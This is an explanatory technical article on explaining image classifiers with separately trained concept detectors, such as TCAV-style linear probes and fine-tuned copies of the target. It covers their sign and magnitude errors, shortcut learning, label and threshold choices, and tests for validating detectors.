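# Explaining an Image Classifier with a Separately Trained Concept Detector: Errors and Validation

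## What a concept detector is used for, and why it is only a stand-in

A concept detector is a classifier that researchers train to recognise a property people have a word for, such as "feline" or "striped". They use it to explain another image classifier, the target model, in terms of that property. They compare the two models on the same images and summarise the comparison as a number, the concept score, which measures how strongly and in which direction the concept is related to one of the target model's outputs. The calculation uses the detector in place of the human concept, which is the property people have in mind, so where the detector's version of "feline" differs from the human one, the score describes the detector's version.

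Suppose we want to know whether a network's "Persian cat" output depends on the image showing a feline. The network is trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023), the most widely used edition of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree. In this class hierarchy, a parent class like "feline" contains child classes like "Persian cat" and "cheetah". *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz et al., 2024) uses ImageNet's thirteen feline classes to try out its concept scores.

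The network could recognize a Persian cat without using the concept we expect, relying instead on long pale fur or on the cushions that Persian cats tend to sit on. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background, and note that ordinary training does not prevent this as long as highways and cars appear together in the data.

For each image, the network computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. Here f is the Persian cat logit, and h is the yes/no prediction, which is +1 if the network classifies the image as a Persian cat and −1 if it does not. A gradient lists the rate at which an output changes as each input changes slightly. The gradient of f with respect to the pixels is positive wherever slightly increasing a pixel value would raise f. Researchers can also take the gradient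 with respect to the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between pixels and logits.

### Why a heatmap does not answer the question

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its influence on the output, often using the pixel gradient just described. For a photograph of a Persian cat, it might highlight the head and flank. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) points out that this shows where the evidence is but not what it is. The highlighted region contains a feline, long fur and a flat face, and any of these could raise the logit. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives a similar example in which highlighted fur texture may matter for telling a husky from a shih-tzu but have no bearing on why the network prefers "dog" to "cat".

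A heatmap also covers only one picture, and the analyst cannot choose which concept it highlights. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) made both objections in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and then tested how well people read heatmaps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written on it. The captions always named the class in one training set and were random in another. The researchers used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to estimate whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people then judged from heatmaps which of the two mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment used a toy dataset with three classes, and the paper proposed a rival method, so this result is modest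 evidence against heatmaps in general. The objection that a highlighted region is ambiguous about what it contains does not depend on this result.

### From example images to a signed number

Methods based on a concept detector differ in their details but share a procedure.

1. Collect concept examples: photographs of felines, and photographs without felines. The set can be small. For some concepts Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from a search engine.
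2. Train a detector to tell the two sets apart. Write g for its numerical output and d for its yes/no decision. The simplest detector is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the target model's own activations. It can also be a full network, for instance a copy of the target model with further training on the concept labels.
3. Run both models on the same images and record h and d for each, or differentiate both models and record the gradients of f and g.
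4. Summarise the relation over all the images as one signed number.

The choice in step 3 produces two families of scores. A gradient score compares the directions in which f and g rise. If the small change that raises the detector's feline score also raises the Persian cat logit, the image counts as positive. A co-occurrence score uses only the decisions. In the symmetric version by Feng and colleagues, the analyst codes the concept as +1 or −1, multiplies it by h for each image and averages the products, which gives a number between −1 and +1. This needs no access to the target model's internals, so it also works on a proprietary model. Feng and colleagues define the concept as a property of the image, independent of any model. An analyst who has no human labels for the images and uses d instead replaces that property with the detector's decision, and this substitution causes the errors.

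A positive score for "feline" and "Persian cat" is supposed to mean that the classifier's "Persian cat" output rises as images become more feline, or that the two occur together more often than apart. A negative score is supposed to mean the reverse, and a score near zero that the concept makes little difference. One would expect a positive score for "Persian cat" and the other twelve feline classes. Scores near zero are the hardest to interpret, because they also arise when positive and negative effects in different images cancel, or when the detector has learned nothing relevant to either model. The original gradient score of Kim and colleagues has a neutral value of 0.5 instead of zero, because it is the fraction of a class's images for which a step in the concept's direction raises the logit. Values above 0.5 indicate positive influence and values below it negative influence.

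### The chain from concept to score

People label images for a human concept, train a detector on the labels, and use a formula to compute a score from the detector. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the others are correct.

Labels are unreliable when people mean different things by the same word. A labeller who takes "feline" to mean house cats will label tigers as negative examples, and a detector that reproduces those labels perfectly will make the same mistake. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured how common such differences are. Its 1,799 participants judged which of two animals, or for half of them which of two politicians, was more similar to a target, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Participants gave the same answer twice 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. The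 study estimates that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning, and its participants overestimated how many others shared their own. Labelling photographs probably produces less disagreement than judging similarity, since nearly everyone would call a tabby a feline. The risk lies with borderline images, such as a stone lion.

Even when the labels are right, the detector can learn a shortcut by relying on a feature that accompanies the concept in the training images, such as grass for "cow". If most of the feline photographs were taken indoors, the detector may learn to recognize indoor scenes instead of felines. High accuracy does not rule this out. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 concepts whose positive examples were all images that an earlier probe had wrongly marked as containing the concept. These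 probes were still right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for normally trained probes and 50% for guessing. They distinguish shortcut learning from a more benign failure, in which the activations hold no information about the concept that a linear probe can use. That failure can be detected from the probe's low accuracy.

A detector can classify well even when its direction differs from the concept's. Suppose the concept raises only the first of two activations, while lighting shifts both up and down together. The probe that best separates images with the concept from images without it will subtract the second activation from the first, because that cancels the lighting. Its direction therefore includes a decrease in the second activation, which is unrelated to the concept. If the target model's logit rises with the second activation and ignores the first, the gradient score will be negative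 even though the concept has no influence on the logit. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) reports this mismatch in real networks. On three datasets where the concept was controlled and its true direction was therefore known, the usual probes separated the images better than a simpler method based on the difference between the two sets' average activations, but their directions matched the concept's less accurately.

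### Names for the errors

Two rates describe a detector's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of images containing the concept that the detector marks as containing it. A detector that marks 90 of 100 feline photographs has a sensitivity of 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of images without the concept that the detector marks as containing it. Lowering the threshold for a "yes" raises both rates. Feng and colleagues replaced human annotators with BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, and asked it a yes/no question in eleven phrasings for each of 64 concepts, such as "wing" and "shiny". When they required at least two yes answers to mark a concept as present, sensitivity was 95%, but only 51% of the labels were correct. When they required six, sensitivity fell to 77% and accuracy rose to 81%, which is only possible if false positives became much rarer. Both rates are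 calculated by treating somebody's labels as the truth, so they can't be used to find mistakes in those labels.

A score can be wrong in two ways. In a sign error, the score is positive when the score for the human concept would be negative, or the reverse. In a magnitude error, the sign is right but the size is wrong. The house-cat detector could produce a sign error by giving a negative score to "cheetah", a class that is plainly feline. A magnitude error misleads anyone who compares concepts. For example, "feline" might rank below "long-haired" for the Persian cat output when the human concepts would rank the other way.

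### Three questions in one score

Even with a perfect detector, a concept score can measure whether the concept occurs with the class, whether a probe can read it from the model's activations, or whether the model's output changes when the concept changes. People who want to know whether a classifier "relies on" a concept usually mean the last.

In the running example, co-occurrence is a poor guide to whether the classifier relies on the feline concept, because every Persian cat is a feline. Any classifier that recognises Persian cats accurately will assign that label almost only to images of felines, whether it uses the face, the fur or the cushions. Feng and colleagues found that the feline concept was present in most of the images that a standard ImageNet network assigned to feline classes, and that the wolf concept was not. This confirms that their score gives sensible results, but any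 accurate network would show the same pattern.

Being able to read a concept from the classifier's activations also doesn't show that the classifier relies on it. Later layers may never use the information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in a review of the field, and a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats a successful probe as a source of hypotheses that researchers must test by intervening on the model.

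*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that the importance a linear probe assigns to a concept can rise even when the classifier has not changed. The paper trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs free of a certain microscope artifact, then inserted the artifact into melanoma images in the test data, varying its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that the probe assigned to the artifact rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total across all the concepts tested. The paper's own method, which divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and the class at once, kept the artifact below 1% in the last two layers. The artifact's true influence need not be exactly zero, since a network can react to an object that was absent from its training data. But because the network was the same in every test and only the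 images changed, the rise in the probe's score cannot reflect a rise in what the network had learned to rely on.

Testing whether the output changes with the concept requires changing the concept. *Hide and Seek* (2026) compares a model's prediction when the concept is visible in an image with its prediction when the concept is hidden, and averages the difference over many images. The method still uses a stand-in for the concept, a vector from the image-text matching model SigLIP, and its scores can become noisy when that vector is poor. The paper advises users to compare the ranking of concepts rather than rely on individual values. "Feline" is harder to test this way because it is hard to say what the changed image should look like. One can edit out a zebra's stripes, but one cannot remove what makes a Persian cat feline and still show a Persian cat. A gradient score avoids this problem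 by considering only a tiny change, usually in the activations. The direction of that change comes from the detector, which learned it by being trained to recognize the concept.

### Origins

Researchers first used linear probes to measure how much information about the output classes each layer of a network holds. In a 2018 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim and colleagues replaced the classes with user-chosen concepts and treated the probe as the definition of the concept. They called the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary a concept activation vector (CAV), and the resulting score TCAV, for "testing with CAVs". The method did not require retraining the target model, and it gave intuitive results, such as a high score of "striped" for "zebra". Kim and colleagues also warn that even a random set of images yields a vector. They therefore retrain the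 probe many times, typically 500, against different random counterexamples, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ consistently from 0.5. This filters out meaningless vectors but does not detect a shortcut in the concept photographs, because those photographs stay the same in every run.

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, objected to the assumption that a straight boundary in some layer can separate images with the concept from images without it. They let the concept be any differentiable function g, and in practice fine-tuned a copy of the target model f on the concept labels. They derived a score from the gradients of f and g that reduces to nearly the same formula as Kim's when g is linear. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, they ranked the attributes of each image by score and measured the share of the bird's labelled attributes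 that came in the top 30. With one standard network the share was 98%, against 73% for TCAV. The gain is large, but it does not show that the score finds the attributes the classifier used, because the labels record only which attributes the birds have. A classifier can ignore an attribute, such as bill colour, even if it is visible in every picture.

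## Choosing and training the detector

Bai and colleagues made their bird detectors by copying the target model and retraining part of the copy. An analyst can also train a separate image classifier for the concept, fit a linear or nonlinear probe to the target model's activations, or ask a vision-language model, such as BLIP-2, whether the concept is present.

| Detector | Access to the target model | Labels | Computing | Errors it invites |
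|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate image classifier | Predictions for a co-occurrence score, pixel gradients for a gradient score | Enough labelled images to train a network | Training a full network | Recognises the concept by features the target ignores |
| Fine-tuned copy of the target | All weights | More than a linear probe, because it overfits more easily | Several rounds of fine-tuning | Keeps the target's blind spots |
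| Linear probe | Activations at one layer, and gradients for a gradient score | A few dozen images can be enough | Minutes | Misses concepts that no straight boundary separates |
| Nonlinear probe | As for a linear probe | Between a linear probe and a full network | Minutes to hours | Combines activations in ways the target never does |
| Vision-language model | Predictions only | None for training, some for checking | One query per question and image | Marks absent concepts as present, answers from context |

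The rows overlap. A copy of the target whose early layers stay fixed during retraining is equivalent to a nonlinear probe with the architecture of the target's later layers.

Linear probes take by far the least compute to train. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues fitted one to every concept with more than ten positive images. Computing activations for about 30,000 images took less than 15 minutes on one graphics card, and each probe then took under two minutes to train on an ordinary processor. Fine-tuning takes more compute. Bai and colleagues allowed up to 200 passes through the training images for each detector and tried seven retraining depths per network. A vision-language model needs no training, but when Feng and colleagues tested BLIP-2 on 64 concepts with 11 phrasings of each question, they had to ask 704 questions per image.

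### Shared layers or independent features

A gradient score compares the gradients of f and g entry by entry, so both gradients must be taken with respect to the same variables. A probe or a partly retrained copy shares the target's activations up to some layer, and the analyst can compare the gradients there. A separate network shares only the input pixels with the target. A co-occurrence score uses no gradients, so it does not require shared variables.

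Bai and colleagues tested how much worse the gradient comparison works when the detector's architecture differs from the target's. They repeated their bird test with all gradients taken with respect to the pixels. The share of labelled attributes in the top 30 was between 87% and 95% when the architectures matched, and between 49% and 62% when they differed. A random ranking of the 112 attributes would give about 27%. They conclude that a common architecture is crucial.

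Another result from Bai and colleagues suggests that the starting weights may matter more than the architecture. The detectors with a different architecture also lacked the target's weights, because a network can't take over weights from a different architecture. When Bai and colleagues kept the target's architecture but started the detector from general ImageNet weights instead of the target's, the share fell from 87% to 58%, about as low as with a different architecture. Some of the drop could be due to lower accuracy, since that detector recognised the attributes with 92% accuracy, against 97% for the one started from the target's weights.

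A detector built on the target's later layers can't recover the information that distinguishes a concept if the target has already discarded it. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, found a likely case in a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They examined concept classifiers that other researchers had fitted to its last hidden layer, and looked up the images with the highest outputs for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant". These images showed dirt fields, such as a horse racetrack, and some were among the top images for more than one animal. Their explanation is that the network merged the animals into one broader feature because an animal's species is of little use for naming a scene. Poor training images for the three concepts could also produce this result. Whatever the cause, an existing explanation method that used these classifiers listed "elephant" as the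 fifth most important concept for the scene class "raft".

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili nevertheless favour detectors that share the target's structure. They split the target at a hidden layer, keep the first part fixed, and retrain a copy of the second part to recognise the concept, starting from the target's weights. They argue that if the target uses a concept, its later layers must be able to extract it, so a copy of those layers should be able to learn to detect it. They conclude that a concept the copy can't learn can't have influenced the output.

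The argument is weaker in practice because training can fail for lack of examples even when suitable weights exist. A failed detector therefore does not prove that the concept had no influence. A successful detector does not prove that the concept had influence either, since the retrained layers may compute something they never computed with their original weights.

An independent detector has the opposite weakness, because it may rely on different features from the scene network. Suppose the scene network recognises sheep by their outline, and a separately trained detector recognises them by wool texture. The detector may find sheep reliably and still yield a gradient score near zero, because making the texture woollier does not change the scene network's output. A co-occurrence score from the same detector would not have this problem. An independent detector is therefore better suited to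 a co-occurrence score, and a detector with shared layers to a gradient score, provided the target still represents the concept at the shared layer.

Some methods combine the two. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) attaches a small network to the target's activations and trains it to reproduce the image representation of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The analyst can then test for any concept by comparing the small network's output with CLIP's representation of the concept's name. This needs no labelled images. The small network draws on every layer of the target, because the later layers may have lost simple features such as colour. Such a detector can have both the target's blind spots and CLIP's mistakes. When Kuroki and Yamasaki tested how well it locates concepts in an image, using their hit-rate measure and one standard network, it scored about twice as high as the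 better of two rival methods for objects (0.44 against 0.22) but lower for colours (0.11 against 0.27), so access to the early layers did not solve the problem with colours.

### Retraining from the last layer backwards

When an analyst starts from a copy of the target, Bai and colleagues propose the following procedure for deciding how much of it to retrain.

1. Copy the target model with its weights, give the copy an output for the concept, and freeze all its layers so that training cannot change them.
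2. Unfreeze the last layer and train it on the concept labels until it stops improving. Measure its accuracy on held-out images, which played no part in the training.
3. Unfreeze the layer before it, train again, and measure the accuracy again.
4. Continue backwards until unfreezing another layer no longer raises the held-out accuracy.
5. Keep the resulting network as the detector g, and compare the gradients of f and g at the activations that enter its lowest retrained layer. Below that point the two models are identical.

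After step 2 the detector is a linear probe on the target's last activations, and it stays one unless retraining more layers makes it more accurate. Retraining more layers did improve accuracy on the bird photographs. In two of the three networks, accuracy levelled off once the output layer and the last two blocks of layers were retrained, and the share of labelled attributes in the top 30 peaked at about the same depth. On a second dataset, with 50 kinds of animal and 60 visible attributes, one of these networks needed retraining one block further back. The right depth therefore depends on the concepts as well as the network.

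The reasoning behind the procedure uses two quantities from information theory. Write X for the image, X_l for the activations at layer l, and C for the concept. The entropy H(X_l) measures how much information the activations carry. The mutual information I(X_l; C) measures how much of it concerns the concept. Bai and colleagues look for the layer with the smallest

H(X_l | C) = H(X_l) − I(X_l; C),

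which is the information unrelated to the concept, among the layers for which I(X_l; C) = I(X; C), meaning that the layer still holds everything the image reveals about the concept. Each layer can only lose information that the previous one had. The solution is therefore the latest layer from which the concept is still fully recognisable.

A layer that comes too late contains too little information about the concept, so both the detector and its gradient are inaccurate. A layer that comes too early contains several alternative signs of the concept, and f and g may rely on different ones. For "feline", the target might use the shape of the face while the detector uses the pattern of the coat. Their gradients would then disagree even though both models respond to cats. Bai and colleagues tested part of this explanation by training the bird detectors with five different random seeds and comparing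 the gradients at one fixed layer. The gradients varied more between seeds when retraining began at an earlier layer.

Nobody can measure the mutual information directly in a large network, so the procedure uses held-out accuracy instead. Accuracy can level off because the labelled set is too small, or rise because an earlier layer gives access to a shortcut. In both cases, the curve looks as it would if it reflected the concept itself. Choosing one depth for many concepts is also a problem, because the best layer for a colour may not be the best layer for the shape of a bill. The bird experiment used the same depth for all 112 attributes.

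Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili also search backwards from the last layer, but stop at the first layer where the detector reaches good accuracy. Their example shows that a linear probe can miss a dependence at an early layer. They trained a network on photographs of dogs and cats in which a caption always named the animal, so the caption "cat" never appeared on a dog. They then tried to detect the caption at the third layer and measured how its presence related to the prediction "dog", on scales where 0.5 means no relation. The nonlinear detector gave 0.78 and 0.89 for the two relations built into the data. The linear probe gave nearly equal scores for these relations and their opposites, so it did not reveal the dependence.

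### Where the labels come from

In the bird dataset CUB, a reasonable way of cleaning labels can change what a detector learns. Crowd workers had marked 312 attributes on about 11,000 photographs and often contradicted one another. Following earlier work, Bai and colleagues took a majority vote for each species, kept the 112 attributes with enough examples, and gave every photograph the attributes of its species. A bird photographed from behind is therefore labeled as having a red breast if most photographs of its species are.

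This removes random mistakes, but it also makes every attribute a fixed function of the species. A detector could score perfectly on these labels by identifying the species and looking up its attributes, without using the breast region of the image. Detectors that start from the target's weights can do this especially easily, because the target classifies species.

The same construction affects the test of the scores. If the detector for "red breast" simply adds up the evidence for all species with red breasts, whatever raises the logit for one of those species tends to raise the detector's output too, so the attribute gets a high score. This could produce a result like the 98% that Bai and colleagues report even if the target never used the colour of the breast. Labels that record what is visible in each photograph would help to rule out this possibility.

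For "feline" the danger is smaller. The class hierarchy supplies the label for thirteen ImageNet classes without extra annotation, and nearly every photograph in them shows a cat. Choosing the negative examples takes more care. If they are random photographs, mostly of objects and landscapes, a detector can separate the sets by recognising animals in general. Including dogs, foxes and other furry animals forces it to learn something closer to the intended concept.

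An analyst who can create the concept examples can break the link between concept and class. In their caption experiment, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili scrambled the pixels of each photograph before adding the caption, so the detector could not infer the word from the picture itself. However, scrambled pictures look nothing like those the target normally receives, so the detector may behave differently on ordinary photographs. The method also works only for concepts that the analyst can paste onto an image.

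If expert labels are scarce, an intermediate model trained on them can label more data for the detector. Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptDistil*, did this for a system that flags fraudulent purchases, using transaction records instead of images. Fraud analysts labelled a small sample, and models trained on that sample then labelled about 460,000 transactions for training the detector. Testing against the analysts' own labels, as Bento and colleagues did, is essential because otherwise reproducing the intermediate models' mistakes would raise the detector's score. Their detector had an area under the curve (AUC) of 78%. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 50%. When they trained the detector jointly with a model that imitates the fraud classifier, the AUC fell to between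 76% and 77%. The drop is small, but it illustrates a general risk that training a detector to help reproduce the target's output can make its version of the concept differ more from the human one.

A vision-language model can replace human labelling altogether, but the wording of the question affects the labels. Feng and colleagues named the object in theirs, asking in effect whether the car in the picture has a wheel. A model can answer that from general knowledge about cars, even if the wheels are outside the frame. The labels then correlate with the class more strongly than the visible concept does, as they do in CUB. An analyst who uses them to relate "wheel" to the prediction "car" will overestimate how often the two occur together. Leaving out the class name avoids this, though the model may still infer the answer from the rest of the picture.

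### Setting the threshold

A co-occurrence score needs a yes/no decision, so the analyst has to choose how much evidence counts as a yes. For BLIP-2, Feng and colleagues tried thresholds of two, four and six yes answers out of 11, where six is a simple majority.

Their paper gives accuracy and sensitivity but no false-positive rate. If both figures pool all images and concepts, the false-positive rate follows from

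accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − false-positive rate),

where p is the share of cases in which the concept is present. The last column below assumes that p is 10%.

| Yes answers required, of 11 | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False-positive rate if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 95% | 54% |
| 4 | 74% | 85% | 28% |
| 6 | 81% | 77% | 19% |

Even at the strictest of these thresholds, only about three in ten positive marks would be correct under this assumption, because cases without the concept outnumber cases with it nine to one. A detector that marked every case negative would be 90% accurate, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose the threshold for a rare concept. The analyst should measure sensitivity and false-positive rate separately, on a labelled sample that resembles the images used for the score.

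BLIP-2 dates from 2023, so its figures are little guide to how a current model would perform, but a current model would still need a threshold. If the model is asked a single question and gives a single answer, the wording implicitly sets the threshold, since "Is there any sign of stripes?" will draw more yes answers than "Is the animal clearly striped?"

A trained detector can also have a threshold that nobody deliberately chose. Bai and colleagues gave more weight to whichever group of images was smaller, those with the attribute or those without. This stops a detector from ignoring a rare attribute, but with the usual threshold of 0.5 it also makes the detector predict that attribute more readily than its true frequency warrants. The threshold doesn't affect a gradient score, but anyone who reuses the detector for a co-occurrence score should choose a new threshold.

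### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network first recognises the fixtures and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted this and compared how well models learn concepts with how well they learn classes. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts on the activations of a standard ImageNet network. They measured average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks images with the concept above those without it. They adjusted this measure to a common frequency because concepts and classes differ in how often they occur.

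The median was 7.6% for the concepts, against 37.5% for the 365 scene classes. For the CUB birds, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared ten scene classes with the five concepts that an existing method ranked as most important for each. Every scene had at least one concept harder to learn than the scene. For example, "bathroom" reached 43%, while "toilet" reached 40%, "shower" 19% and "bathtub" 11%. They recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

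The comparison somewhat favours the classes. The scene classifier was a whole network trained to recognise scenes, whereas the concept classifiers were linear and used activations from a network trained for another task. Using the scene network's activations instead made no significant difference, but more flexible concept classifiers might have done better. A network can also use weak evidence. A blurred white shape may not be enough to identify a bathtub, but it may still make "bathroom" more likely when tiles and a mirror are also visible.

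The percentages are low partly because the measure is demanding. At a frequency of one in 365, a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% would be right in only about 4% of the cases it marks, though it would look respectable on a balanced test set. A rare, hard concept such as "flat face" will therefore produce a less trustworthy score than "feline", even when the detectors look about equally accurate.

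### Choosing the images

The images used to train a detector can affect it as much as the method does. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted two sets of linear probes to one layer of a scene-classification network, using labelled images from ADE20k for one set and from Pascal for the other. For 32 concepts that occur in at least 1% of the images, both sets worked fairly well, with average AUCs of 92% and 88%. Yet the directions they found for the same concepts differed greatly, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). For "rock", the similarity was −0.02.

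This can affect the sign of a gradient score. If two probes for "rock" point in nearly perpendicular directions, a logit can easily rise along one and fall along the other. The analyst would then report a positive or negative influence depending on the photographs used to train the probe.

Differences in content probably explain part of the disagreement. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but in 0.5% of those from ADE20k. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Chance may explain some of the rest, because when a probe is fitted to a few hundred positive images in a layer with hundreds of dimensions, many directions can work about equally well. Fitting two probes to separate halves of one collection would measure this effect. If they disagree as much as probes fitted to different collections, the analyst needs more images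 rather than a different collection.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing images that resemble the target's training data. A supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* describes a way to check this without concept labels. The analyst runs the target on the new images and records its predictions, then resets its last layer and retrains that layer on the same images to reproduce those predictions. The other layers stay fixed, so perfect agreement is possible in principle. For the scene network, the retrained layer matched 63.7% of the original predictions with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. For a bird classifier and test images from its own dataset, it matched 89.3%. Part of the gap between Pascal and ADE20k may be due to size, since ADE20k has nearly twice as many images. A low figure is still a sign that the collection covers too little of what the target learned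 to distinguish, and that a detector trained on it may not work well on the images the target was built for.

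## Testing the detector before using its scores

The usual test of a detector is its accuracy on held-out images from the same collection as its training images. If the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, most of those in the held-out photographs will too, and a detector that has only learned to recognise grass will pass.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, half of them with cows. Grass appears in 90% of the photographs with cows and 10% of those without. The table compares a detector that reports a cow whenever a photograph contains grass with one that recognises cows but errs on 10% of photographs, whatever the background.

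| Test photographs | Number | Marked by the grass detector | Marked by the cow detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Cows without grass | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Grass without cows | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Neither | 450 | 0 | 45 |

Both detectors have an accuracy of 90%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. A larger test set from the same source would only make these estimates more precise. The detectors differ on the 100 photographs that show a cow without grass or grass without a cow. The grass detector gets all of these wrong, with a sensitivity of 0% on cows without grass and a false-positive rate of 100% on grass without cows. The cow detector is still right on 90% of them. Real detectors tend to fall between these two, because they use features of both the animal and the pasture.

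### Separating the concept from its surroundings

To check for this shortcut, the analyst collects photographs of cows on beaches, cows in barns, and pastures without cows, and tests the detector on each group separately. Fifty photographs per group are enough to reveal the shortcut in a detector like the one in the table, although a rate near 50% would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

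Large image classifiers show the same weakness. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of the waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. The shortcut can also be an object. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that one CLIP model's accuracy on baby pacifiers differed by 62 percentage points depending on whether a baby was in the picture.

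Accuracy can drop on unusual backgrounds for reasons other than the background. CounterAnimal, which *SwordBench* (2026) describes, contains natural photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP does markedly worse on the unusual ones. But when *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) replaced the backgrounds with grey and cropped the pictures to the animal, a gap remained. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes most of one CLIP model's failures to confusion between similar animals. The animals in the unusual photographs may also be harder to recognise, for instance because they are farther away. Photographs of pastures without cows avoid this ambiguity, because a hard-to-recognise animal cannot explain a "yes" when no animal is present.

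An analyst still choosing between kinds of detector can use a harsher test. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) pairs similar animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, and trains on photographs in which each appears against only one kind of background. The test photographs include the reverse pairings. Because animal and background are equally good cues in training, a failure shows which cue that kind of detector picks up more easily. It does not predict the error rate of a detector trained on mixed backgrounds.

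### How far accurate probes miss the concept

The tests above require the analyst to suspect a particular shortcut. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked for shortcuts across 148 concepts at once. They used ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and took concept images from Broden, where annotators have outlined each object. The concepts were the kinds of object that appear in at least 150 images and cover at least 1% of the image. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on a late layer, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it, and tested it on 100 of each. The layer has far more activations than there were training images, so every probe separated its training images perfectly.

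The probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained only on false positives were nearly as accurate as the normal probes and pointed in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity to the normal probes was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two different objects found in the same room. Part of the 0.62 is inevitable, because the normal probe's output determined which images the other probe was trained on. Some false positives also share real features with the concept. For "dog", the researchers suspect that features of living animals caused the false positives, and those features are part of what makes a dog recognisable. The comparison therefore does not measure how much of a normal probe's success comes from shortcuts.

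They propose three kinds of measure that address this more directly.

*Hard accuracy* is a probe's accuracy after replacing the background of each test image with a random image that lacks the concept. A probe that relies on the background should score poorly on this measure.

The *segmentation score* is the share of a probe's positive contributions that comes from inside the object's outline. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, so the analyst can calculate how much each position in the layer contributes to the sum. A probe that spread its evidence evenly across the image would score the object's share of the image area, so the score has no fixed pass mark.

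*Augmentation robustness* measures how much a probe responds to changes that leave the concept in place, namely flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and Δz is the change in the activations, then

robustness = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖.

A value of 1 means none of the change lies along the probe's direction. A random direction in a layer this large would score above 0.99, so values that look high can still indicate a problem.

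The table gives the averages for several kinds of probe. "Pooled" probes first add up each feature over all positions, so they cannot give a feature more weight in one corner than in another. "Outline-trained" probes learn to reproduce the object's outline instead of a yes/no label.

| Probe | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
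| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Standard, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Outline-trained | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Outline-trained, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Average of standard and outline-trained, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

The standard probe was barely better than guessing when the backgrounds were new. The outline-trained probes had the lowest accuracy on ordinary tests and the highest on hard ones, so an analyst who chose by ordinary accuracy would have rejected them. Pooling helped on nearly every measure and needs no outlines.

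The probe based on the difference of averages had the lowest hard accuracy, although Pahde and colleagues found that its direction matched the concept better than a standard probe's. Their result probably differs because they controlled the concept in their images. In ordinary photographs, the average image with a cow also differs from the average image without one in everything that accompanies cows. The standard and outline-trained probes improved with more training images, but this probe did not, because a few counterexamples hardly change an average.

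Hard accuracy may exaggerate the problem, because a cut-out on a random background is an unnatural picture and an object that covers 1% of the image may leave little trace in a late layer. None of the probes exceeded 61%, which could mean that they all relied on shortcuts or that the target model no longer recognised the objects. Running the target model on the same pictures would help to distinguish these explanations, since the probe is at fault if the model still classifies the objects correctly.

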